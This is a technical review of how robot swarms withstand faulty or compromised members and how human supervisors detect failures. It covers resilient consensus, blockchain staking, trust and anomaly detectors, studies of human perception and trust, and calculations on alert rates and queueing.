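W-MSR needs more links than plain averaging because robots discard some of the values they receive. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight robots in two groups of four. Each robot has links to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 10, the other at 20, and *F* is 2. Each robot receives two values that differ from its own, both from the other group, and discards them. No robot ever changes its value, so the groups never agree, even though all eight robots are healthy. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same failure in robot teams with too few links. With *F* = 1, the eight robots could agree and withstand one bad robot.

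LeBlanc and colleagues worked out exactly which networks are sufficient. For any two groups of robots that don't overlap, either every robot in one of the groups must have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least *F* + 1 robots across the two groups must. If the groups hold different values, at least one healthy robot then receives more outside values than it can discard, which draws the groups' values together. This condition applies when bad robots send the same false value to all their neighbours. If they can send different values to different neighbours, a stricter condition is sufficient: in any two such groups, at least one robot must have at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group.

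Under the first condition, every robot needs at least 2*F* neighbours. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, note that such dense networks are a problem for robots with limited range and energy. A swarm using W-MSR can withstand bad robots only if they make up less than half of the swarm, so at most two out of five or ten out of 21. For an odd number of robots, reaching this maximum requires a link between every pair, or 210 links for 21 robots.

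Withstanding a small, fixed number of bad robots is much easier. Five robots that are all in contact with one another can withstand two bad ones among them. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the swarm keeps this tolerance as it grows if each new robot listens to at least five existing robots. But a swarm that grows this way to 100 robots may still tolerate only two bad ones.

The links in a moving swarm keep changing, but the rule still works if the network meets the condition at regular intervals. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 robots, one of them bad, in a network that was guaranteed to meet the condition only in every tenth round. In the other rounds, about half of the links dropped out. The healthy robots still reached agreement, but more slowly.

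However, a supervisor may be unable to find out how many bad robots the swarm can withstand at a given moment. Checking this for an arbitrary network is a coNP-complete problem, and no known method for such problems stays fast as networks grow.

### More bad robots than planned

Suppose the robot with the value 22 is also compromised and sends 70, while *F* is still 1. Each of the three healthy robots discards one 70 and includes the other in its average. Their values rise to between 32 and 37 after one round and eventually to 70. With *F* = 2, they would have stayed between 18 and 21.

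One bad robot over the limit can therefore remove the protection entirely, even though the robots still agree. LeBlanc and colleagues add that a swarm may survive more than *F* bad robots if the attacker chose poorly which ones to compromise. So a swarm that still works may already be over its limit.

### Robots that stake tokens on their reports

Strobel and colleagues' method makes robots pay to send information. The robots share a record called a blockchain. Each robot keeps a copy, and the robots add entries by majority agreement. A program in the blockchain, called a smart contract, manages the payments.

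The swarm has to estimate what share of a floor is white. A robot stakes 40 tokens to submit an estimate. When the contract has received as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those too far from the current swarm estimate and averages the rest. Robots with accepted estimates get their stakes back and split the stakes of the rejected robots equally. For example, if the contract rejects three of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots share 120 tokens and gain about nine each.

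Every robot also receives a basic payment of 20 tokens when the record reaches block 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where a block is a batch of new entries. These payments let all robots take part at first but soon become rare. With at least 15 seconds between blocks, a robot can receive at most 12 payments in ten hours, which is enough for six estimates if it never earns its stake back.

The researchers tested this on 24 Pi-pucks, which are e-pucks with an added computer. The robots exchanged data only within 10 cm of each other. The true share of white tiles was 25%, and up to nine robots always reported 0%. Even with nine such robots, or 37.5% of the swarm, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of 15 correct reports and nine zeros would be about 9.4 points too low. The hardware tests had only five runs per setting, but 20 runs per setting in simulation gave similar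 results. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below three points.

The first average includes every estimate, so the method needs an honest majority from the start. With nine of 24 robots reporting 0%, the first average is about 15.6%, which is closer to the honest estimates than to the false ones. If 12 robots reported 0%, it would be halfway between them. Strobel and colleagues also concede that an attacker with more than half of the robots could make the shared record untrustworthy.

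In a one-hour test with eight robots, the blockchain software used about 26% of each robot's processor capacity and at most 16% of its memory. In a simulated ten-hour run with 120 robots, the record grew to 73.6 megabytes, a small fraction of a 16-gigabyte memory card. Delay is the more serious problem, because a robot estimating a property of the floor can wait 15 seconds for the next block, but that is too long for a command to avoid a collision.

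An empty account does not prove that a robot is compromised. In one simulated run, two of the 18 honest robots earned far fewer tokens than the others because they had submitted early estimates based on only a few readings. Alerting the supervisor to every robot with a low income could therefore flag healthy robots that had been unlucky at the start.

### Newcomers and false identities

Strobel and colleagues fixed the membership of the swarm before each run. If robots can join later, an attacker can add robots or make one robot pose as several. Zakir and colleagues showed in 2026 that the token method can fail even when all the newcomers are honest. They simulated eight robots, half of them Byzantine, and then added honest ones. The swarm had already settled on a false estimate, so the contract rejected the newcomers' correct values as outliers.

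In their alternative, the robots vote on whom to remove. About every eight minutes, each robot compares the others' recent estimates and lists the robots it suspects. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots can vote only after they have contributed a set number of valid estimates. Requiring ten estimates instead of one reduced the number of honest robots removed, and the swarm found at least as many Byzantine robots. But even with ten, it sometimes removed honest robots, especially when the Byzantine ones were hard to distinguish from them.

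Both methods use the content of the robots' messages and need enough honest robots for comparison. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by examining how a message arrives. For example, the radio signal carries traces of its path, which can help reveal that several supposed robots are really one. Each message gives the receiver a trust value between 0 and 1. A single value may be little better than a guess, so the receiver collects them and calculates a range that very probably contains the link's true average. It uses data from the link only once the whole range is above one half. The calculation accounts for repeated checks, which would otherwise raise the chance of trusting a bad link by luck.

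In the hardware trials, five honest robots had to agree on a heading while three malicious ones posed as nine. Over 35 trials, the method never classified a compromised link as trustworthy. It needed about 40 trust values per link, on average, to classify every link correctly. An earlier trust-based method let through about 70 malicious messages per trial, and the group settled on a heading outside the honest robots' range every time. When three robots were building a shared map, the new method also protected them from an attacker trying to add and remove obstacles.

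In simulations with 500 honest and 500 malicious robots, the method classed none of the 250,000 compromised links as trustworthy. The simulations drew each trust value independently from the hardware data, so they do not show what happens if the same interference distorts many receivers' trust values at once. A drawback of the method's caution is that a robot has to do without its neighbours' data until it trusts them.

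### A robot with an aim of its own

A compromised robot can also do harm through its movements. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studies a swarm that spreads out to watch an area. Each robot is responsible for the points closer to it than to any other robot, and moves towards the middle of this region. Every three seconds, the robots broadcast their positions and recalculate their regions. They therefore leave any place that another robot already covers, and if an attacker controls that robot, the place may go unwatched.

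Whether a movement is normal depends on where the other robots are. Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network on 350 simulated tasks in which every robot behaved normally. The network receives a robot's distances and directions to the other robots and the edges of the area, and estimates how likely a healthy robot in that position would be to make each possible movement. The detector then compares the robot's actual movement with this estimate.

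Reporting every robot that makes one improbable movement would cause too many false alarms. If 5% of normal movements look improbable and occur independently, more than half of all healthy robots will make at least one within 15 steps. The best detector instead averages the logarithm of the probability density over all of a robot's movements. If nine movements have a density of 5 and a tenth has a density of 0.0001, the tenth lowers the average from 1.6 to 0.5. A long series of slightly improbable movements also lowers the average.

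The tests covered five types of antagonist, with 1,000 simulated runs for each and 206 hardware runs in all. The simulated swarms had 3 to 20 robots and the real ones 3 to 5. In simulation, the detector found at least 80% of the antagonists of each type and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of healthy robots. It found somewhat fewer antagonists on hardware, where it sometimes missed a robot that had misreported its position. The detector relies on the positions that robots broadcast, so an obvious addition would be to have neighbours measure those positions independently.

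A false-alarm rate of 5% is high when attacks are rare. With 50 healthy robots for every antagonist, the detector would flag 2.5 healthy robots for every 0.8 antagonists, so only about a quarter of its detections would be correct. A robot's classification can change during a run, as it can with Tarapore and colleagues' detector, so an alert should stay on the display until someone deals with it.

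Wenger and colleagues distinguish antagonistic behaviour from merely anomalous behaviour. A robot with a slipping wheel deviates from the plan without any purpose, whereas an antagonist deviates to achieve something the swarm is meant to prevent, and may adapt if it knows which faults the detector looks for. This is why the researchers trained the network only on normal behaviour, not on a list of known attacks.

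However, the detector cannot make this distinction. It measures only how improbable a robot's movements are, and an earlier version detected two kinds of faulty robot as well as an antagonist. Labelling a robot "antagonistic" on a supervisor's display would therefore overstate what the software has detected. "Unusual movement", with the robot's path on a map, would be more accurate.

Once the swarm has detected an antagonist, the other robots can ignore its position when they divide up the area. In an example run, one of these robots then moved towards the place the antagonist had occupied, and the swarm covered the whole area with one fewer robot.

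### When a person still has to know

The researchers' summary of the token economy, published under the same title on the robotics news site Robohub (2023), stresses that the swarm neutralises harmful robots "without human intervention". This is enough when one robot has a defective floor sensor. The other 23 can do the task without that robot, so the software need only log the event.

The case for telling someone is much stronger if other robots may have the same weakness. Robots in a swarm often share a design and run the same program, so an attacker who finds a way into one can probably use it on others of the same type. Kaminsky and colleagues mention that security testers gained full control of several commercial robots made by Unitree.

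The risk to a swarm depends heavily on whether its robots are compromised independently. Suppose a swarm of 24 can withstand up to nine compromised robots, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised. If these events are independent, as the k-out-of-N model assumes for failures, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If all the robots share one flaw, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker exploits it throughout the swarm, the chance of losing the whole swarm is 5%. The first compromised robot may be the only warning of such an attack. Its neighbours can ignore its messages, but a person has to withdraw the other robots, correct the software or replace the passwords.

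*Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) examines an attacker who takes over one robot after another. The usual method of discarding extreme values can then fail even if the number of compromised robots at any one time never exceeds the number it is designed to tolerate, partly because robots that have just recovered can also cause problems. A supervisor who sees only the current number of compromised robots would miss that the attack is moving between robots, so the alert should also list which robots were affected and when.

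Strobel and colleagues' shared record could help with such an investigation. It shows indisputably which robot sent each message, and investigators can read it after recovering just one robot. But the record is reliable only while most of the robots are uncompromised, so the supervisor should save a copy as soon as there are signs of an attack.

The supervisor may also need to act when there is no attacker. Strobel and colleagues note that a robot might keep reporting 0% white tiles because its wheels are spinning on a black tile, a screw on its sensor has come loose, or its communication program has crashed. The contract takes away the robot's influence in each case, but someone still has to free the stuck robot, and a program that crashed on one robot may crash on the rest. People may not be able to tell malice from malfunction, but they can check whether the affected robots share a software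 version or location.

Each removal also reduces the swarm's tolerance for Byzantine robots, particularly if the removed robot was honest. Removing three honest robots from a swarm of 24 with nine Byzantine ones raises the Byzantine share from 37.5% to 43%. A running count of excluded robots can stay in the background at first, but it should prompt an alert well before the swarm reaches its tolerance limit, or if several exclusions occur in quick succession.

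In a surveillance task, even a single antagonist may justify an immediate alert. The swarm can send another robot to the place the antagonist occupied, but the attacker presumably chose that place for a reason, and the supervisor may want to send someone to look.

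## Experiments on whether people notice degraded swarms

Automatic detection would matter much less if supervisors could see on a screen that something was wrong with the swarm. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by showing them simulated swarms in which some robots no longer act with the rest, and most of the results are discouraging.

In *"Is something amiss?"* (2021), August Capiola of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several colleagues had people identify when a flocking swarm was degraded and estimate how badly. Robots in a flock travel together by adjusting their movements to those of their neighbours. The swarm was degraded to the extent that its robots had broken from consensus and no longer moved with the group. People were not competent at either task. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (Capiola, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and found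 the same.

A supervisor who noticed that a flock was degraded could call up a list of robots and check it, even without knowing how severe the degradation was, but one who misses the degradation has no reason to check.

In the replication, the researchers also tested an automatic measure, cluster analysis, which sorts items into groups by how close or similar they are. They found that the clusters in a simulated swarm correlated with its reliability. Robots that stop following their neighbours tend to fall behind or wander off and form small groups of their own, which would explain the correlation. The researchers want better clustering methods for use in real time, and think their results can help designers choose what to display.

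Clusters describe the whole swarm, so they would not by themselves identify the faulty robot. A healthy flock may also split to pass an obstacle, so a split does not always indicate a fault. Anchoring could be even harder to detect this way, because the group may remain a single cluster.

### Faulty or malicious

Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, set people a harder task. Participants monitored an idealised simulation of a search-and-rescue swarm and had to both detect degraded behaviour and decide whether faulty or malicious robots were causing it.

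Participants' accuracy depended on the kind of degradation, so no single figure describes how well people detect a degraded swarm. Software also has difficulty detecting faults that barely change a robot's behaviour.

How much participants interacted with the swarm made no significant difference to their accuracy. This may be because a whole group's response to a command reveals little about any one member. Interaction does help when O'Keeffe and colleagues' robots test a suspect, but those tests address a single robot. Participants also chose how much to interact, so those who were struggling may have interacted more, which would hide any benefit. An experiment that assigned people to interact a lot or a little would show whether interaction helps.

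Bullock and colleagues conclude that detection and classification are both difficult and will tend to require careful swarm design and specific training for operators.

### One faulty drone among six

A faulty robot should be easiest to find in a very small group. In *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020), 50 people recruited online watched videos of six simulated drones flying to inspection sites. One drone had a degraded motor, which pushed it sideways and limited it to 40% or 70% of its normal top speed. Each drone averaged its own velocity with its neighbours', so the defect pulled the whole group off course, leaving it 21 metres from its target in one task and 10 metres in the other.

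In the first task, 51% of participants identified the part of the group that contained the faulty drone, and 11% picked out the drone itself. In the second, the figures were 41% and 17%. A random guess among the six drones would be right 17% of the time, although the comparison is rough because many participants pointed to a group instead. Participants still rated the identification as fairly easy, at 3.75 and 3.99 on a five-point scale where 4 meant "easy". This misplaced confidence may be worse than the errors, because a supervisor who finds the task easy is unlikely to double-check.

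Part of the difficulty is that a healthy drone may slow down to stay connected to a faulty neighbour, according to Pang and Liu's companion study, *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020). Both drones then look faulty, much like the sources and victims that Cui's stress ratio is meant to separate. In the companion study, one or two of six drones were faulty, and the swarm performed three tasks in sequence. Viewers judged whether the swarm was affected with 55% accuracy in the first task, close to chance, and with 96% and 89% accuracy in the next two, when accumulated errors had already spoiled the flight.

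Pang and Liu's remedy for faulty drones depends on such judgements, because each drone weights its neighbours' velocities by how much the supervisor trusts them. With the settings recommended in the companion study, a healthy drone gives a neighbour at close range a weight of 1 if the supervisor trusts it and 0.2 if the supervisor considers it failed. If all six drones are close together, the failed one contributes 0.2/5.2, or 4%, to a healthy drone's new velocity, compared with 17% under plain averaging. But if the supervisor mistakenly marks a healthy drone as failed instead, the failed one contributes 1/5.2, or 19%, which is slightly worse than plain averaging. The method works well with correct ratings, so it would be safer to take them from a detector than from a person watching the screen.

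### Why the group is easier to see than its members

Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Motion perception of biological swarms*, studied how people see large groups move. They turned a recording of 256 schooling fish into white dots on a black screen. Sixteen students memorised a short clip and then had to pick it out from a pair, while randomly moving dots replaced some of the fish.

The students still chose correctly three times out of four when only 7% of the dots, or about 18 of 256, moved like the fish. When the researchers shifted the dots' positions at random, so that each dot kept its path but the dots no longer formed a school, the students needed 18%, or about 46 dots, to do as well. The 7% figure comes from a fitted curve, since the lowest level tested above pure noise was 13%, but the students clearly did better with the intact school.

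In a second experiment, four experienced observers judged which way the dots were moving. Each dot disappeared after about a sixth of a second and another appeared elsewhere, so nobody could follow a single fish. The observers could still judge the school's direction when 12% of the dots belonged to it. They needed a similar share for dots moving in a spiral (14%), but only 6% for dots that outlined a rotating square. Seiffert and colleagues conclude that people see a swarm as one overall motion, without the help that a rigid shape gives. Unlike a dot in the square, a robot in a swarm has no fixed place, so its neighbours' positions don't show an observer exactly where it should be.

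People can see a swarm through so much noise that they can still steer it, but this probably makes faults harder to find, because a flock can still look like a flock when many of its robots misbehave. This is an inference, as nobody in these experiments had to find an odd dot. The students did notice that some dots differed, since they described the school as a coherent motion with some deviant members. But healthy fish also differ, with those near the centre of the school often moving at less than 2 degrees of visual angle per second and those at the edge moving at 30 to 50. A robot with dead motors in the middle of such a group would therefore hardly stand out.

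Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, found that people were good at recognising three swarm behaviours against background noise: gathering at a point, flocking and spreading out. Gathering was the easiest. How well people recognised flocking also depended on how long they watched, which matters for a supervisor who only glances at the display between other duties.

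Seiffert and colleagues suggest replacing the individual robots on the display with an abstract picture of the swarm's motion, which may be easier to monitor. That seems reasonable for steering, but it would also remove the supervisor's already small chance of spotting a faulty robot, so faults would have to be detected automatically.

### How lost robots change trust

A supervisor who learns of failures, from the display or from an alert, may rely less on the robots that still work. In 2020, Capiola and others showed people recordings of foraging swarms that had lost some of their robots. The viewers were more willing to rely on a swarm in a future task if it had lost 5% or 15% of its robots than if it had lost 20% or 50%. But a swarm with fewer robots may also find fewer targets, so the viewers could have been reacting to poor results.

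Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2021, *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, in which 23 members of the public each supervised six simulated swarms of 256 robots. One minute into each three-minute trial, some of the robots failed and an on-screen panel reported the failure. Participants could then change the swarm's heading once, and they earned ten cents for every target the swarm found. The researchers expected people who had lost trust to change the heading sooner.

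| Robots lost | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Willingness to rely (1–5) | Time before changing the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 s |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 s |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 s |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 s |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 s |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 s |

Trust and willingness to rely were lower at 50% than at 5%, and people intervened sooner, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that losses don't matter, because the pandemic cut recruitment short and the researchers calculated that their sample could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than those they observed. Each participant's intervention also changed what the swarm did next, which made the trials harder to compare.

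*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) describes an online study in which every participant saw several levels of robot loss. The analysis controlled for the number of targets the swarm found. People were still less willing to rely on a swarm that had lost more robots, and they rated it as less cohesive, worse at avoiding obstacles and finding targets, and less efficient at exploring. Visible losses therefore seem to reduce trust by more than the drop in performance can explain.

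The researchers interpret this as system-wide trust, meaning that people judge a system as a whole and trust the other components less when one is bad. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) describes the same tendency in earlier research on automation.

Some of the lost trust may be justified, however. The participants rated their willingness to rely on the swarm, and a swarm that has lost robots has fewer spares for the next task, even if it has performed just as well so far. By Bjerknes and Winfield's formula, a group of ten e-pucks that has lost three has an 87% chance of lasting another 100 minutes, compared with 99.5% for the full group, so a supervisor would be wrong to trust both equally. To separate justified caution from unjustified distrust, an experiment would have to tell participants how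 many robots the task needs.

Performance still strongly affects trust. All of Pang and Liu's videos included a faulty drone, but the swarm compensated for it in only some of them. Average trust in the swarm was about 2 out of 5 when the group flew off course and about 4 when it stayed close to its planned route. The study had no video of six healthy drones, so it is unclear whether the faulty one still reduced trust when the swarm compensated. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) reports on 20 trials in which novices used a robot cloakroom. Their trust depended mainly on performance and reliability, and not on whether the robots moved in a grid or more freely.

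### Whether to show losses that do no harm

Even when a supervisor can safely ignore a dead robot, the display could still show the loss.

The main argument for showing degradation to supervisors is that people are poor at noticing it themselves. A supervisor who gets no information about losses has to judge the swarm by its performance, which may give no warning when the robots work as a team. Hamdan and colleagues warn that an operator who fails to abandon a swarm in time may put robots, or even human lives, at risk.

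They also describe the opposite danger, that an operator loses trust and aborts a mission too early. This is the main argument against showing harmless losses. If each grey dot on the map makes the supervisor less willing to rely on the swarm, a supervisor who sees many of them could abort a mission that would have succeeded.

The trust studies don't show that hiding losses would prevent this, because they compared swarms that had lost different numbers of robots. A test of the display would have to compare the same losses shown and hidden. Hiding losses is also risky, because a supervisor who later finds ten dead robots in a field may stop believing the display.

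Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show both the swarm's performance and its health, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works or over-trust one that is doing badly. A running count such as "37 of 40 robots working, 30 needed, search on schedule" could do this without raising an alert. The number needed is the most useful part, because without it the supervisor has to guess whether three lost robots matter, but it is also the hardest to supply. Where engineers don't know it, showing the task's progress next to the count would still give the losses some context.

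### Trained operators and long shifts

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, with only minutes of experience with the swarm. A trained operator might watch the same type of swarm for months, learn what its normal movement looks like, and find out after each alarm whether there was a fault.

Professionals may also respond to failures differently. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. The pilots monitored four drones at a time for errors and chose one to strike a target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone was unreliable. This did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it increased their workload.

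The result suggests that expertise may protect against system-wide trust, but the study had only 13 pilots, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it had no group of novices doing the same task. Four drones are also few enough to judge one by one. Even a highly experienced supervisor cannot form an opinion of each robot in a swarm of 256, and may have to trust or distrust the swarm as a whole.

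Training could also improve detection but leave it too poor for real missions. The experiments were easier than real supervision in one important respect, because participants knew they were looking for faults. In Pang and Liu's study every video contained a faulty drone, and in Hamdan and colleagues' study robots failed in every trial. Seiffert and colleagues expect real missions to last eight hours or more, with supervisors who have other duties and cannot watch continuously. An operator who is excellent at recognising a degraded flock in a three-minute test may miss one in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift. To test whether training is enough, researchers would need to train people for weeks and then have them supervise full shifts in which faults are rare.

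## Calculating how many alerts a supervisor will get

People seldom spot a faulty robot on a screen, so the supervisor depends on alerts from the software. Designers can estimate the number of alerts before they build anything if they know how often the robots fail, how often the software checks them and how often a check is wrong.

### Why most alerts can be false

If failed robots are replaced, a swarm of 100 working robots with an MTBF of eight hours will have 100/8 = 12.5 failures an hour on average. Without replacements, it would lose about 12 robots in the first hour and only about five in the eighth, because fewer would be left to fail. The eight-hour MTBF comes from *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003), which also found that the robots studied were available less than half the time. At that rate, keeping 100 robots working would take more than 200.

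Now suppose that software checks every robot once a minute and wrongly flags a healthy robot in 2% of checks. The 2% is illustrative, though Tarapore and colleagues' simulated swarm misjudged healthy robots for a similar share of the time. With 6,000 checks an hour, the software produces about 120 false flags an hour. If it also finds every real fault, reports each one once and turns every flag into an alert, the supervisor gets 132.5 alerts an hour, or one every 27 seconds, and only about one in eleven is for a real fault.

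This result surprises people because a detector that clears 98% of healthy robots sounds trustworthy, and they overlook how rare faults are compared with checks. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of it in automated structural inspection. In network security, where software may check every packet of data, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that even optimistic false-alarm rates would require more than 37,000 analysts on each shift.

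If the detector finds every fault, the share of alerts that are right is

1 / (1 + *c* × *f* × MTBF),

where *c* is the number of checks per robot per hour and *f* is the false-alarm rate per check. Here that is 1/(1 + 60 × 0.02 × 8), or 1/10.6. The number of robots drops out, because a larger swarm has proportionally more faults and more false flags. More reliable robots make each alert less believable: with an MTBF of 24 hours, only one alert in 30 would be right. For half the alerts to be right with an MTBF of eight hours, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2% per check. Checking every ten minutes would have almost the same effect, but the software would find each fault several minutes later.

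### Waiting for a second flag

A simple way to reduce false alerts is to alert the supervisor only after two flags in a row. If errors are independent, a healthy robot gets two false flags in a row with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. At 6,000 checks an hour, that makes 2.4 false alerts instead of 120, and five in six alerts are correct. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on alarms in business processes, calls this delayed firing and treats the number of flags required as a setting to optimise.

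But whatever caused the first error is often still there a minute later. A robot driving through soft soil or searching alone will look just as odd at the next check. Suppose that after a false flag, the next check of the same robot is also wrong half the time. The 120 false flags then form about 60 episodes an hour, and half of these last long enough for a second flag. The supervisor gets 30 false alerts an hour, and only 29% of all alerts are right.

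*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) shows how strongly false alarms can cluster. One volunteer's phone raised 1,197 false alarms in 13.5 hours. Ignoring repeats for 30 minutes after each alarm reduced these to 14. Evenly spread alarms would have left about 27, so the phone must have had long periods without any false alarms.

A short delay before each alert may still prevent many false alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites intensive-care data in which a 14-second delay cut false alarms by half and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. These delays work because many clinical alarms end within seconds. How long a swarm should wait depends on how long its false detections last, which engineers can measure in trials with healthy robots.

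Waiting for a second flag in a row also delays the detection of real faults, by more than one check if the detector is unreliable. A detector that flags a faulty robot in 80% of checks takes an average of 1.25 checks to produce one flag and 2.8 to produce two in a row. At 50%, the averages are two checks and six. A fault that comes and goes within a minute may never get a second flag. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in screening people, where stricter criteria miss more of the true targets.

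### The supervisor as a queue

Even a detector without false alarms can produce more work than one person can do. If the supervisor can fix each robot remotely in two minutes, 12.5 failures an hour take 25 minutes to fix. If each repair takes five minutes, the supervisor can fix only 12 robots an hour, so the backlog grows without limit.

Long waits begin well before that point, because failures arrive irregularly. If failures are random and repair times vary widely around their average, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

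average wait = repair time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the supervisor's time that repairs take up.

| Minutes per repair | Minutes of work per hour | Average wait before a repair starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1.4 minutes |
| 3 | 37.5 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 50 | 20 minutes |
| 4.5 | 56 | 68 minutes |
| 5 | 62.5 | Grows without limit |

If each repair takes four minutes, the supervisor has ten free minutes an hour, but a robot still waits 20 minutes on average. The supervisor must also use this free time to deal with false alerts. If each repair takes two minutes, the supervisor has 35 free minutes an hour, and 120 false alerts in that hour would leave only 17 seconds to examine and dismiss each one.

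Some requests should therefore never join the queue. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) starts from Naor's rule that a customer joins a queue only if the service is worth more than the wait. If a repair saves 30 minutes of a robot's work and each repair takes five minutes, the robot should join with up to six others ahead of it.

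Raeissi and Farinelli note that Naor's rule ignores what happens to a robot that doesn't request help. In their simulation of water-monitoring boats, a boat that continues alone fails with probability 0.9 if its battery is low, but only 0.2 if it is about to lose its connection. The boats learned by trial and error when to call the operator, taking the length of the queue into account. This cut their idle time by up to 68% compared with a queue in which every boat waited its turn. However, the boats always had a correct diagnosis of their own problems, and they trained with fixed rates of events and repairs. The learned rule could work poorly if a storm affected the whole fleet at once.

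### When an alert is worth the interruption

To decide whether to send an alert, designers can compare the expected costs of sending it and of staying silent. Let *p* be the probability that the robot is faulty, *L* the loss that the supervisor can avoid by acting now, and *C* the cost of the interruption. An alert costs *C* whether or not the fault is real. Silence costs *L* if the fault is real and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *p* × *L*. The system should therefore alert the supervisor when

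*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) derives a more detailed version for email. It counts only the loss that builds up between the alert and when the person would have looked anyway. If a supervisor reads the list of dead robots every hour, an alert can tell them about a dead robot at most an hour sooner. *L* is zero if the supervisor can do nothing about the fault, however serious it is.

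*A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) reports that irrelevant interruptions that call for action lead to errors and slow down the main task. A false alert also wastes more robot time when more robots are waiting for the supervisor. If three are waiting, a false alert that takes two minutes to dismiss wastes six minutes of robot work.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reasoning to single simulated robots that handle objects. Software watched each attempt, and an alarm would stop the robot and restart the task. On a scale where a restart counted as 1 unit, a typical successful attempt counted as 0.1. In one of the two main tests, stopping a failing attempt early saved about 0.09 units on average, whereas an unnecessary restart added about 1.24. One false alarm therefore cancelled the benefit of about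 14 correct ones.

With 14% of attempts failing, that monitor would have given a net benefit only if it had stopped fewer than 1% of the successful attempts, but it stopped 7%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would have been worth using in the main tests only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2% to 3.3%. These limits are per attempt, so they can't be compared with the 2% per check in the swarm example, and they depend on penalties the researchers chose. When the same alarms triggered a short recovery movement instead of a restart, the extra penalty fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Still, no real monitor did clearly better than leaving the robot alone in the main tests.

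### The rule applied to three robots

The table applies the threshold rule to a dead robot, an immobile robot that still signals, and a robot that may be compromised. It assumes that an interruption is as bad as losing ten minutes of one robot's work, or ten robot-minutes. The probabilities for the immobile robot are the shares of correct alerts calculated above, and the one for two flags assumes clustered errors.

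| Robot | *p* | *L* (robot-minutes) | *p* × *L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, in open ground | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | Log it |
| Immobile but signalling, one flag | 0.09 | 56 | 5 | Wait for a second flag |
| Immobile but signalling, two flags | 0.29 | 56 | 16 | Alert |
| Possibly compromised | 0.01 | 6,000 | 60 | Alert |

The software gives a probability near 1 that the dead robot has failed, but a supervisor at a screen cannot revive it. If the supervisor could restart it remotely, and it would otherwise wait an hour for someone to notice it, an alert would avoid the loss of nearly 60 robot-minutes and be worthwhile.

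The figure for the immobile robot comes from Bjerknes and Winfield's trials, in which ten e-pucks needed 492 seconds longer to escape from a robot with broken motors than from a dead one. If the supervisor switches the signals off after two minutes, the nine healthy robots save up to 372 seconds each, or 56 robot-minutes in total. The decision depends on whether the supervisor can switch the signals off remotely. If not, *L* may again be close to zero.

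For the possibly compromised robot, the table assumes that an attacker could use the same weakness to stop all 100 robots for an hour, and that a prompt response would prevent it. An alert is then worthwhile if the probability is above 1 in 600. Almost any suspicion would exceed that, so the rule could send the supervisor many alerts about attacks that never happened. Both numbers are also guesses, because there is no equivalent of an MTBF for attacks. It would be better for the software to make simple checks first, such as having neighbours measure the robot's position, and to combine any remaining suspicions into one alert. An attacker who knows the rule might also provoke false flags to keep the supervisor busy.

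### Ways to send fewer alerts

When several alerts are waiting, the software can rank them by the expected loss avoided per minute of the supervisor's time. A two-minute task that saves 56 robot-minutes then comes before a ten-minute task that saves 100. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a widely used industrial guide, covers ranking by the severity of the consequences and the time left before they occur. Ranking does not reduce the work, so in an overloaded queue the supervisor may never reach the robots at the bottom. The software also has to recalculate the ranks while robots wait, because a rank can become outdated, for instance when a robot with a slow battery leak nears the point where it can no longer return.

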